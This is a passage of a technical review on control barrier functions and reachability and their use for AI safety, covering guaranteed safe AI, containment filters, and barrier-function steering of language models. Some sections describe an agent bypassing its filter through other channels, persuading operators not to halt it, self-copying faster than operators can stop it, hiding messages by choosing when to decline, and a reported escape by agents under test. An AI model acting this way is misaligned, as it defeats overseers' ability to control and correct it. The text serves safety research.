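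The CBF condition also contains the gradient of h, multiplied by the dynamics. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bound propagation to gradients and replaces each product of uncertain quantities with linear bounds. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, because a linear function on a triangle takes its smallest value at a corner. If the bounds on a triangle are inconclusive, the method splits it at the midpoint of its longest edge.

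They compared their program with dReal, a solver that searches for a state violating the conditions and reports when none exists. Their benchmarks include several systems with two variables and a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. Their program proved that the conditions hold over the entire state space in all six cases.

| Neurons per layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
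| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The largest network took less than three minutes, while one with two layers of 64 neurons took 36 minutes, so the difficulty of the system can matter more than the size of the network. Most of the splitting happens where h or the condition is close to zero.

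The number of variables has a stronger effect. A verifier that has to divide the range of every variable into eight parts examines 64 regions for two variables, 4,096 for four and about 70 billion for 12. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a similar verifier, and its bound on the size of the regions has the number of variables as an exponent.

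ReLU networks, whose neurons all compute max(0, ·), allow a different proof. Such a network is linear on each of many pieces of the state space, so the gradient of h is constant on each piece. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) check only the pieces that the boundary h = 0 crosses and the places where these pieces meet, because the gradient jumps there. On each piece they first try a simple test that is sufficient for safety, and solve the full nonlinear problem only if that test fails. They also train the network to have fewer pieces along the boundary, and add any counterexample to the training data.

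Reducing the number of pieces matters because a layer of 64 neurons can divide a two-variable space into up to 2,081 pieces, a four-variable space into up to 679,121 and a 12-variable space into up to about 4 trillion. Zhang and colleagues say that dReal typically handles only three variables or small networks, and that earlier exact methods for ReLU networks need too much computation for systems with many variables.

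### Solving a smaller problem

An engineer can design the function for a simpler model, called a reduced-order model, and use a second controller to make the machine follow it. A quadrotor's safety filter might treat velocity as the input, so its state is only three position coordinates. The second controller then tilts the aircraft to produce the requested velocity. Errors in following that velocity act like the unmodelled current on the boat. If they stay within 0.2 m/s and α = 0.5, the engineer can allow for them by drawing the line 40 cm before the actual limit.

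The guarantee now depends on the 0.2 m/s limit, which someone must establish for the full 12-variable system. A quadrotor flying at 10 m/s cannot stop instantly, so the filter must keep its commands slow and gradual. The simple model makes the computation possible, but the aircraft has to fly slower than it otherwise could.

Decomposition splits the state into parts and solves a smaller problem for each. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) lists it among the main ways to scale up reachability calculations. Suppose a drone in a rectangular room can accelerate independently along each axis. Its position and velocity make up six variables, but each axis can be solved separately using only two. With 100 grid points per variable, this replaces one grid of 10¹² points with three grids of 10⁴, and the split adds no error.

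Treating each axis separately is no longer exact if the axes share a limit. If the drone can accelerate at no more than 5 m/s² in any horizontal direction, only 3.5 m/s² is guaranteed along each of the two horizontal axes. The distance needed to stop from 10 m/s along one axis then rises from 10 m to 14 m. If there is a pillar in the room, the calculation for one axis can show that the drone is able to stop before the pillar, but not that it is able to swerve round it, because swerving involves both axes.

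When the parts affect each other, each can treat the others as disturbances. A convoy of ten trucks has 20 variables, but each truck's safety depends mainly on its gap, its speed and the speed of the truck ahead. A grid for these three variables has 10⁶ points, instead of 10⁴⁰ for all 20. If every truck can brake at 5 m/s², a truck at 20 m/s behind one at 15 m/s needs a gap of 17.5 m. Coordinated braking would allow shorter gaps. The guarantee fails if the truck ahead stops faster than assumed, for example because it hits something.

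If a verifier rejects a learned function, a smaller set defined by the same function may still be usable. Suppose the boat's thruster can push it at 1 m/s, and the right bank is 9 m from the centre line. At x metres to the right of the centre line, a current pushes the boat towards that bank at x/6 m/s, so beyond 6 m the thruster cannot overcome it. If a network has learned h = 7 − x, the set h ≥ 0 wrongly includes the positions between 6 m and 7 m. Raising the threshold to h ≥ 1 leaves exactly the recoverable positions on that side.

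An engineer who shrinks the safe set to h ≥ 1 has to check the new boundary from scratch, because the original condition, ḣ ≥ −αh, allows h to fall at h = 1, whereas the smaller set needs an input with ḣ ≥ 0 there. There may be no threshold that works, since a subset of a safe set need not be controlled invariant. Shrinking also removes a larger share of the volume when there are more variables. If the certified set is 10% narrower in every direction, it keeps 81% of the original volume with two variables, 28% with 12 and 1.5% with 40.

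### How hard the check can be

No known method checks every network quickly, even for the simplest condition, that h is negative throughout the failure set. To see why, take a logical puzzle such as "a or b must be true, and a or b must be false". Let a and b be numbers between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and define

h = min(1, a + b) + min(1, 2 − a − b) − min(a, 1 − a) − min(b, 1 − b) − 2.

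Each of the first two terms reaches 1 only when its half of the puzzle is satisfied. The next two terms subtract a positive amount whenever a or b lies strictly between 0 and 1. The function is therefore never positive, and it equals zero exactly at the puzzle's solutions, which here are a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1. A ReLU network with one layer of four neurons can compute it.

Any puzzle made of such "or" conditions becomes a network in the same way, with one neuron for each condition and one for each variable. If the failure set is the whole box of values, h is negative throughout it exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Deciding whether such puzzles have solutions is the standard NP-complete problem, so a verifier that was always fast would solve every one of them quickly. This is a worst-case result, and verifiers are often much faster on the networks engineers train.

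### Systems with helpful structure

Linear systems are much easier. For ẋ = Ax, the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 is forward invariant exactly when AᵀP + PA has no positive eigenvalue. This matrix has one row per variable, so a computer can check a system with hundreds of variables in well under a second. However, ellipsoids fit box-shaped constraints badly when there are many variables. The largest ellipsoid inside a box fills 79% of it with two variables but only 0.25% with ten.

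In a monotone system, raising one variable never lowers the rate of change of any other. Suppose 1,000 rooms exchange heat and each has a thermostat that responds only to its own temperature. To show that every room stays between 15 and 25 °C, it is enough to check that no room cools when all are at 15 °C and that no room warms when all are at 25 °C. If one room reaches 25 °C while the others are at or below it, that room warms no faster than it would if they were all at 25 °C, so it does not warm.

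Symmetry can remove variables. The car example used the gap to the wall because the positions of the car and the wall matter only through their difference. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) applies the same idea to a quadrotor with 12 state variables and spherical obstacles, each described by its centre (three numbers) and radius (one). Shifting the quadrotor and an obstacle together in any direction, or turning them together about the vertical, does not affect safety, so four of the 16 variables can be removed. One function of the 12 remaining relative variables then works for every obstacle, whereas a single function for ten obstacles at once would need 48 variables.

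Leaving out too many variables makes the function wrong. For a planar aircraft, Bhave and Khound tried relative coordinates that omit the direction of the obstacle. An aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it, while one approaching from above can brake with its engine, which may be much stronger than gravity. Without the obstacle's direction, the function cannot account for how quickly the aircraft will stop, and in their experiments the aircraft flew into obstacles.

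They give a test that an engineer can apply before training to check whether symmetry alone justifies a set of coordinates. They then prove that if the learned function satisfies the conditions on a region of relative coordinates, it works for every obstacle while the system stays in that region. For the quadrotor, they checked those conditions only on samples, so they have not proved that the learned function satisfies them throughout the region. The theorem also assumes that a single input can satisfy the conditions for all obstacles at once, but such an input may not exist, as with the car squeezed between two others.

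## Stating AI safety properties as invariant sets

The methods above protect machines whose dynamics engineers can write down and whose state they can measure. Some researchers want similar guarantees for advanced AI systems, including agents that run software, spend money and advise people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

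The world model corresponds to the dynamics. It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution covers random disturbances, and the set covers disturbances with a known range but unknown probabilities, such as wet brakes that slow the car at between 4 and 5 m/s². The specification corresponds to the safe set. It assigns each pair of controller and world model a number between 0 and 1. For the car, this could be the lowest probability, over all the allowed distributions, that the car never leaves its safe set. The verifier corresponds to the program or person that checks a certificate.

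Barrier functions are one way to produce this guarantee, though they are not part of the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues say that control engineers can often guarantee that a controller will stay in a safe region, and they allow specifications that limit the probability of reaching given states. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a sound bound and a proof short enough for people to check. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Prajna's sum of squares for the weakening spring would reach level 10, while a neural barrier function tested only on random samples would fall well below 8.

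The proposed deployment resembles a safety filter. The verifier must approve every output of the AI system, a monitor looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system can take over.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has run a programme on this agenda since mid-2024. Dalrymple led it at first and has since become its technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. Nora Ammann now directs it.

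Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) describes a programme that is building open-source tools for AI agents to write mathematical models, specifications and proofs. She lists barrier functions among the classical certificates that the tools should support, and control barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales among those that neural networks can represent. The programme plans for the tools to store each certificate with the model it certifies, along with any counterexamples. One planned application is to certify the joint behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

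ARIA also moved £18 million of the programme's funding from training AI models to tooling, because general AI systems had improved faster than it expected. Ammann now thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", so the programme emphasises making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the invariants concern programs rather than moving machines. As of May 2026, tooling was fully funded, some money for applications was unallocated, and the programme was due to end in late 2027.

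### An agent with a budget

Suppose an AI agent runs a job on 20 rented servers that cost $2 an hour each. It can close at most 5 servers an hour, and it pays for each hour before that hour's closures take effect. The specification is that its account balance must never go below zero.

The state consists of the balance b and the number of servers n. Each hour the balance falls by 2n dollars, and then the agent opens servers, keeps the same number or closes up to 5. With 20 servers running, closing them all as fast as possible costs 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 100 dollars. If the balance is $90, the account is still in credit but overspending is certain, because after three hours of closing servers the balance is zero and the last 5 servers still cost $10.

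The table gives the smallest balance from which the agent can wind down.

| Servers | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance needed | $0 | $10 | $30 | $60 | $100 | $150 |

The states with at least this balance form the viability kernel, and an account with no servers is a resting state. A filter can calculate next hour's balance and number of servers, and allow a proposal only if that balance covers the wind-down. With $150 and 20 servers, the agent may keep all 20, because it will have $110 left and winding them down takes $100. It may not open 5 more, because winding down 25 takes $150. An hour later, with $110, it must close at least 4 servers, because the next balance will be $70, which is enough to wind down 16 servers but not 17.

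### The argument from five premises

The filter never asks why the agent wants more servers. The general argument for such filters has five premises:

1. Harm is a set of states.
2. The filter can measure the state in time to act.
3. The model covers everything that the agent and others may do.
4. Every channel through which the agent can act passes through the filter.
5. A recoverable set exists, and someone has certified it.

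If all five hold, the induction used for safety filters shows that the system never reaches a harmful state. The agent's aims then do not matter, at least for that harm. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the purpose as high-security containment that still lets people get useful information out of the AI system, and does not claim that it gives the system good goals.

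### Harm as a set of states

The current state shows whether an account is overdrawn, but many harms depend on what would otherwise have happened. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose two accounts each hold $0, one because the agent wasted the money and the other because a customer failed to pay. The agent has harmed only the first owner, although the balances are the same. Adding a record of past payments to the state helps, but the world model still has to calculate the payments that would have happened under a different decision, because no record contains them.

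Engineers can limit something easier to measure than harm, but a capable agent may then stay within the limit and still cause the harm. If the owner limits the agent to 20 servers to control spending, the agent can rent 20 larger ones at $8 an hour and spend four times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as Goodhart's law.

Ammann replies that a specification does not have to capture everything people value. It can define which states a system may enter in one particular context and exclude any doubtful ones. This works for a warehouse robot or a bank account, though excluding doubtful states makes the system somewhat less useful. It is much harder for a general assistant, because nobody can list in advance all the contexts in which people will use it.

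### Measuring the state in time

If the server company reports its charges three hours late, an account that shows $200 with 20 servers running may hold only $80. A filter that knows the number of servers can subtract the missing $120, but one that relies on the agent to report that number has no such protection. Yu (2026) notes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that errors in observations or in a model's memory can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Predicting accurately on average is therefore not enough to show that a system is safe.

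Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that for most serious AI threats nobody can collect the necessary data about the starting state. His example is a Google project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same resolution, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that a guarantee often needs only a bound. The filter needs to establish only that the balance is at least $100, not its exact value. This answers Dickson when the relevant variable can be measured roughly, but not when it is something like how much a person trusts the agent, which nobody can reliably bound.

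### Covering everything that may happen

The server model leaves out other users of the account. Suppose two agents share an account with $150, and each runs 20 servers and can close 5 an hour. Each agent's filter passes because $150 covers its own $100 wind-down, but together the agents need $200. If the server company closes only 5 servers an hour for the whole account, they need $360. Prices can also change, and if they may rise to $3 an hour per server, one agent with 20 servers needs $150 instead of $100.

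Ammann calls a model that allows for all such possibilities a sound overapproximation. It must include everything that can happen, and it may include things that cannot. The critics doubt that anyone can build one for the most dangerous cases. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing tool, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because its proponents must then show that the world model matches the world. Dickson points to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the onboard software would be free of certain bugs. That guarantee did not cover the physical landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of Mars missions.

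Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also suggest accounting for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, the guaranteed probability falls to about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

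The two sides disagree most concretely about machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years. Ammann thinks a much smaller calculation is enough to show that a virus cannot infect people. It would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in an overapproximation.

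However, Dickson also mentions inserting DNA directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. That route does not depend on the proteins Ammann would check, so her calculation could be correct and still miss a harm. Each route would need its own model. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biologists know enough to build such models, since the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

### Every channel of action

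An agent that cannot overspend from its own account might still use a stored credit card, ask another agent to rent servers, or persuade an employee to rent them. *Containment Verification* (2026) similarly proves properties only of the actions that an AI agent takes through a verified interface. The proof does not cover direct Python calls, file or network access that bypasses the interface, operating system bugs or hardware faults. It applies to a formal description of the interface, not to the Python program that runs.

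OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how this premise failed in July 2026, when agents under test escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked another company's systems.

A partial remedy is to verify the layers underneath. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, and discuss building up from simple, tamper-resistant components. Dickson asks how a customer could know that a machine matches the one described in a proof, or that an online chatbot is the verified program. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but concedes that they require trustworthy hardware. These measures can close technical channels, but they do not control what an employee does after reading the agent's message.

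### A certified recoverable set

A correct filter is useless if no recoverable states exist. If the 20 servers came with 30-day contracts, the agent would owe $28,800 as soon as it signed, and closing servers would save nothing. No action could then protect a $10,000 account. Switching a system off can also be dangerous. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a halt.

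*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every safe case of arbitrarily high complexity, however much computing power it has. A filter can keep its guarantee despite this limit by rejecting the actions it cannot certify, though the owner loses some useful ones. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to verify. A filter avoids this problem because it checks the proposed action, not the network that proposed it.

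Dickson accuses proponents of promising failure rates of 0%, and says that any guarantees will cover only short periods. Agustín Martínez Suñe responds in a comment that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so a guarantee need not promise zero failures. Ammann answers the point about short periods with the argument behind backup filters. That argument is sound wherever a backup controller can still recover the system after the few steps that the verifier checks. The backup for the servers is to close 5 an hour, but nobody knows what the backup would be for an agent that gives political advice.

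A proof can also succeed without proving anything useful. *Containment Verification* describes a case where the verifier accepts the proof and all the automatic checks pass, yet nothing monitors the relevant actions when the program runs. The checks do not test whether each part of the safety condition ever applies. For example, "no server labelled *test* may exceed the budget" is true of any agent that never uses the label.

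AI systems may soon make the proofs much easier to produce. Dickson expected this in 2024, but thought that modelling and specification would remain the harder tasks. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, people will have to put their trust mainly in the specifications and assumptions, so her programme is developing tools to help people examine them. She and Dickson largely agree about where the difficulty lies, but disagree about how much AI can help.

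### What remains of the agent's aims

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion rules out only the specified harm. An agent can stay within its budget and use all 20 servers to send spam, or spend all of it without doing any useful work.

An AI system's answers can also affect people, since it might hide a message or a dangerous feature in a design that meets every specification. Ammann suggests asking only for solutions that a verifier can prove to be both correct and unique. The system can then only give the right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Over 1,000 questions, though, its choices of when to decline could convey up to 1,000 bits, enough for a short message. A commenter on Ammann's post also asks how much economically valuable work has only one right answer. Most essays, designs and business plans don't have a single right answer.

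### Why software is easier than people

The state of a program is a finite list of values in memory, and another program can read them exactly. Its dynamics are human-written instructions that the processor carries out the same way each time. An invariant such as "the balance covers the wind-down" can therefore hold exactly, given correct hardware. Engineers can also rewrite a program to make it easier to verify. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core, formally proven correct, that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in real systems, including a helicopter.

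No known list of variables determines what a person will do next, and no known rule gives their next state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest assigning each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. As with bounds on model error, a set that is too small may omit what really happens, and one that is too large can leave no safe states. If an employee can withdraw any amount from the agent's account at any time, no balance is recoverable. If the bank's software limits the employee's future withdrawals to $200 in total, $300 is enough for 20 servers. This limit restores the guarantee without requiring anyone to predict what the employee will do.

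Large groups are sometimes easier to model than individuals. Suppose each of a million homes has a 1% chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at any moment, independently of the others. Total demand is then about 20 megawatts, and it will almost never differ from that by more than 1 megawatt. A grid operator can plan for this without knowing which homes will use their kettles. But if a popular television programme ends and many people fill their kettles at once, the homes are no longer independent, and the calculation is wrong. Ammann therefore considers guaranteed safe AI suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for problems that depend on particular individuals or for making chatbots safe.

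### Candidate properties

The table describes six properties people might want in an AI agent. A property can be stated as an invariant set if engineers can write down the system's state and dynamics and name an action that keeps it safe.

| Property | State | Dynamics | Recovery action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and compute limits | Balance or compute used, jobs running | Each job uses resources until it stops | Close jobs | Fits |
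| Access permissions | Credentials, who holds them and what they open | Users grant, copy and revoke credentials | Revoke access, change passwords | Fits within a managed system |
| Reversible changes | Data, backups, age of unchecked changes | Data change and backups expire | Restore a backup | Fits for stored data |
| Ability to halt | Processes running and which obey a stop command | Processes start, copy themselves or lose contact | Stop them or switch to a backup | Fits for the machinery |
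| No deception | What the agent treats as true, what listeners believe | Messages change beliefs in unknown ways | Correct the message | Does not fit |
| No long-run harm to society | No agreed list | No reliable model | Often none | Does not fit |

A training run with a compute limit must start shutting down before it reaches the limit. If a run may use at most a million processor-hours on 10,000 processors, and stopping it safely takes half an hour, the stop command must come by the time the total reaches 995,000 processor-hours. Dalrymple and colleagues include legal limits on compute among their examples, along with hardware that stops working after a fixed time.

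For permissions, the filter has to block any sequence of actions that would let the agent open a protected file before the sequence is complete, even if the agent cannot open the file now. For example, an agent that can create accounts and give them any role could open the file in two steps. Once the agent has read a password, removing its access to where the password was stored does not help. If changing the password takes ten minutes and logging in takes a second, the state is no longer recoverable.

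Reversibility can disappear without any visible change. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent corrupts a file. After 30 days, every backup contains the corrupted version. If someone audits the files every 20 days and restoring one takes a day, the company can recover any corrupted file that the audit detects. If the audits are 40 days apart, the last good backup may be gone before the next audit. A backup can't undo an email sent to a customer, but the company can hold outgoing emails in a queue for an hour so that someone can cancel them.

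A working stop command does not guarantee that operators can halt an agent that copies itself. Suppose they can stop 100 of its processes each minute, and every remaining process then starts another. From 190 processes, they finish in five minutes. From 200, the number never falls, and from 210 it grows, even though the command still works on every process. The filter should therefore refuse new processes long before the count reaches 200. Halting the agent also depends on the operators choosing to give the command. An agent could persuade them not to without tampering with the stop mechanism, and a model of that mechanism does not cover this.

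The main difficulty with deception is identifying what the agent treats as true. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a rule against lying, or against giving advice that the system "believes" is harmful, requires a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models. *Containment Verification* excludes truthfulness and non-deception from its method because they depend on the meaning of an agent's output. A program can check that every number in a report matches the accounts, but true statements can still mislead. An agent with 20 servers and $90 can truthfully report that the account is in credit while omitting that overspending is certain. The owner may act on the report before it is corrected.

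Long-run harm to society is hard to state as an invariant set because people disagree about which outcomes count as harm, and the effects depend on how millions of people respond. A model that allows every response probably has no safe states, because people can harm society whatever the agent does. Excluding some responses would require evidence that nobody has. Ammann limits guaranteed safe AI to fields with a solid scientific basis whose dynamics are not mainly chaotic. Dalrymple and colleagues include an AI system that designs ways to stabilise the climate, but only as one of their more ambitious examples.

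Someone can still pick a measurable quantity that contributes to such harm, like a factory's emissions of a pollutant, and use a filter to keep it below a limit. The certificate does not show whether the limit is low enough, which is a question for scientists and regulators.

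## Barrier functions and reachability applied to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To apply a barrier function to it, researchers must first define its state. Some use the text written so far. Others use the hidden state, which is the vector of internal activations the model computes at a given layer and token. Still others use the outside world that the text affects.

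The choice of state determines which part of the problem is hard. If the state is the text, the exact dynamics are easy to write down because each step only appends a token, but nobody has an exact rule for which texts are harmful. If the state includes the outside world, failures such as a car crash or an empty bank account are easy to define, but the dynamics through which a model's words affect them are much harder to write down.

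### Filtering the next token

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) puts a safety filter between a language model and the random draw that picks its next token. The state is the whole text x, including the prompt, and the control input is the next token t. A small classifier scores the text as positive, neutral or negative, and the barrier function h(x) is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. For example, a text with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has h = 0.3.

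At each step the filter deletes every token that would bring the score below γ·h(x), then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This enforces the discrete barrier condition with γ = 1 − η, so γ is the share of its current score that the text must keep. For example, if the text scores 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the next text must score at least 0.2. Suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.3 and "awful" 0.2, and the resulting texts score 0.6, 0.25 and −0.3. The filter deletes "awful" and raises "good" to 0.625 and "fine" to 0.375. With γ = 1, only "good" would remain.

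A longer article, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), proves that this is the smallest change that satisfies the condition. It measures change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let P be the model's distribution, P(A) the total probability of the allowed tokens, and P_A the rescaled distribution. For any distribution Q over the allowed tokens,

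D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_A) − ln P(A).

The last term does not depend on Q. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when Q = P_A. The change in the example is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and with γ = 1 it would be −ln 0.5 = 0.69.

If an allowed token exists at every step, the score never goes below zero. Miyaoka and Inoue do not prove that one always exists. Their program tests tokens from most to least likely until 30 pass.

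They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B with 50 five-token openings from Reddit, and let the model add up to 30 tokens to each. They selected openings that the classifier rated positive but that the unfiltered model continued into a text with a negative h. GPT-5-mini then scored the finished texts from 0 to 1 for naturalness and positiveness.

| Filter | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
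|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

For γ up to 0.8, the filter raised GPT-5-mini's positiveness score only to between 0.35 and 0.39, although the filter's own classifier rated the texts as positive. At γ = 1 the score rose much further, but the filter rejected about 350 candidates for every token added. At that setting, a text that opened with "I agree with you on" ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely" and "#fun". That text satisfies the barrier condition, so meeting the condition implies little about a text's quality.

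The classifier was trained on complete texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter that checks the score after every token would cut off at "clumsy". They also tried a version that draws three tokens at a time and checks the score only at the end of each group. All of its texts were positive. A comparison method that picks the best of several three-token candidates, without filtering any out, produced non-positive texts 30% of the time with two candidates, 2% with four and never with five.

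If only the content of the text matters, a text generator, unlike the car, can stop at any moment and stay stopped, so almost every text that is not yet harmful is recoverable. The filter still has to choose where to stop, because cutting a sentence short can make it harmful. For example, "Take the whole bottle back to the pharmacy" becomes dangerous advice if the text stops after "bottle".

### Layers as time

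A filter on hidden states needs a rule for how they change. Each layer of a modern neural network adds a correction to the vector it receives. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain why this resembles a differential equation. In a simple network of this kind, the vector z changes from layer k to layer k+1 according to

z(k+1) = z(k) + w·Σ(W(k)·z(k)),

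where W(k) is a matrix of trained weights, Σ applies the same simple function to each entry, and w is a number. A computer that solves ż = Σ(W·z) in steps of length w does exactly the same calculation, with the depth of the layer playing the part of time.

The approximation is good if the network has many layers and w is small. For example, the solution of ż = −z that starts at 1 reaches 0.368 after one unit of time. Ten layers with w = 0.1 give 0.349, and 100 layers with w = 0.01 give 0.366. But a trained network has a fixed number of layers, and its steps may be large. As in the earlier example ẋ = 5x(1 − x), a single long step can leave a set that solutions of the differential equation never leave.

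The hidden state at any one layer also changes from token to token, which gives a language model a second time axis. Some filters act on the hidden state as it passes through the layers, and others act between tokens.

### Steering through the first token

Two works in Rodríguez Abella and colleagues' reference list apply barrier functions to language models. One is CBF-LLM. The other is by Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*. They place one extra token in front of the prompt and let a controller move its vector freely as it passes through the layers. The state consists of the vectors of all the tokens, and the input is the velocity of the first one. The other vectors follow the network's own rule, in which each vector moves under the influence of the others. The last vector determines the next token, so the barrier function is

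h = (toxicity threshold) − (toxicity score of the text with that next token added).

The input directly affects only the first vector, which then influences how the last one moves. The input therefore appears in the second derivative of h but not in ḣ, as the car's brakes did with the gap. Silvestre and colleagues handle this in the usual way, by applying the barrier condition twice.

They prove that h is then a valid CBF if two conditions hold. The gradient of the toxicity score must be nonzero except well inside the safe set, and moving the first vector must be able to push the last one in every direction. They also prove that the second condition holds for almost every choice of the network's attention matrices, which control how strongly the tokens influence each other. It fails only where a certain determinant is zero. This determinant is an analytic function of the matrix entries and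 is nonzero for at least one choice of them, so the choices that make it zero have zero volume.

"Almost every" applies to each state separately, so the result does not guarantee that any network has a nonzero determinant at every state. Suppose the determinant were w − x, where w is a weight and x the state, both between 0 and 1. At any given state, only one weight makes the determinant zero. But every network has a zero determinant at some state, namely x = w. For a particular trained model, someone has to check the determinant at every state the model may visit.

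The control input is also unlimited, although the first token may have little influence. If the last token gives the first one 0.1% of its attention, the controller has to move the first vector roughly 1,000 times as fast as it would with full attention. The theorem also covers only a single pass through the layers. Each new token requires another pass, whose starting state must again lie in the safe set. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller to later work and report no experiments.

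### Staying a set distance inside the boundary

A filter that only keeps h above zero lets the toxicity score come as close to the threshold as it likes. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, use the same model and the same first-token input, but require h to stay above a margin ε. Their barrier Lyapunov function,

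V = ln( h / (h − ε) ),

grows without limit as h falls towards ε. Whenever h is below a chosen target, the filter requires V to fall at a set rate, which forces h back up. In their simulation ε is 0.1 and the target is 0.3. At h = 0.2 the filter then requires h to rise at 0.115 per unit of time or faster, and at h = 0.4 it lets h fall at up to 0.28.

They prove that h never drops below the target, or below its starting value if that is lower. If h starts between the margin and the target, it must already be rising at the required rate. The margin can also compensate for errors in the classifier. The method needs a smooth classifier, so an engineer may have to replace the real one with a smooth approximation. If the two never differ by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation guarantees a margin of at least 0.06 on the original.

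The proof assumes that the controller updates its input continuously and without limit, and that the state stays where the determinant and the classifier's gradient are nonzero. The simulated transformer has two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was h = 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a filter like that of Silvestre and colleagues. But h fell below the margin of 0.1 in 1.3% of the runs, which the theorem rules out in continuous time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's time steps caused this but have not confirmed it.

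The extra distance took about 56 times as much control effort. An adversarial disturbance of size 0.1 pushed the state over the threshold in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the old one. At size 0.2, the rates were 65% and 78%. The old filter was designed only to keep h ≥ 0, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain would remain if that filter were designed to keep h ≥ 0.1 instead. Singh and colleagues say they make no claims about deployed language models.

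### Correcting the hidden state between tokens

Other researchers train a classifier on the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses and treat its boundary as the edge of a safe set. SaP, which Xin Chen, Yarden As and Andreas Krause published in 2025, uses linear classifiers, which give the safe set flat sides. According to *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), SaP replaces an unsafe hidden state with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints, using gradient descent while the model is writing. Such a projection does not use the dynamics of the hidden states, so moving the current state into the safe set does not by itself guarantee that the next state will be in it.

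Tran and colleagues developed BarrierSteer, which allows curved boundaries and uses a barrier condition. Its barrier function h is a five-layer network that takes z_t, the hidden state at layer 20 for token t. They train h on responses that people or automatic classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe. Every token gets the label of its whole response, so even the harmless opening words of an unsafe response count as unsafe examples.

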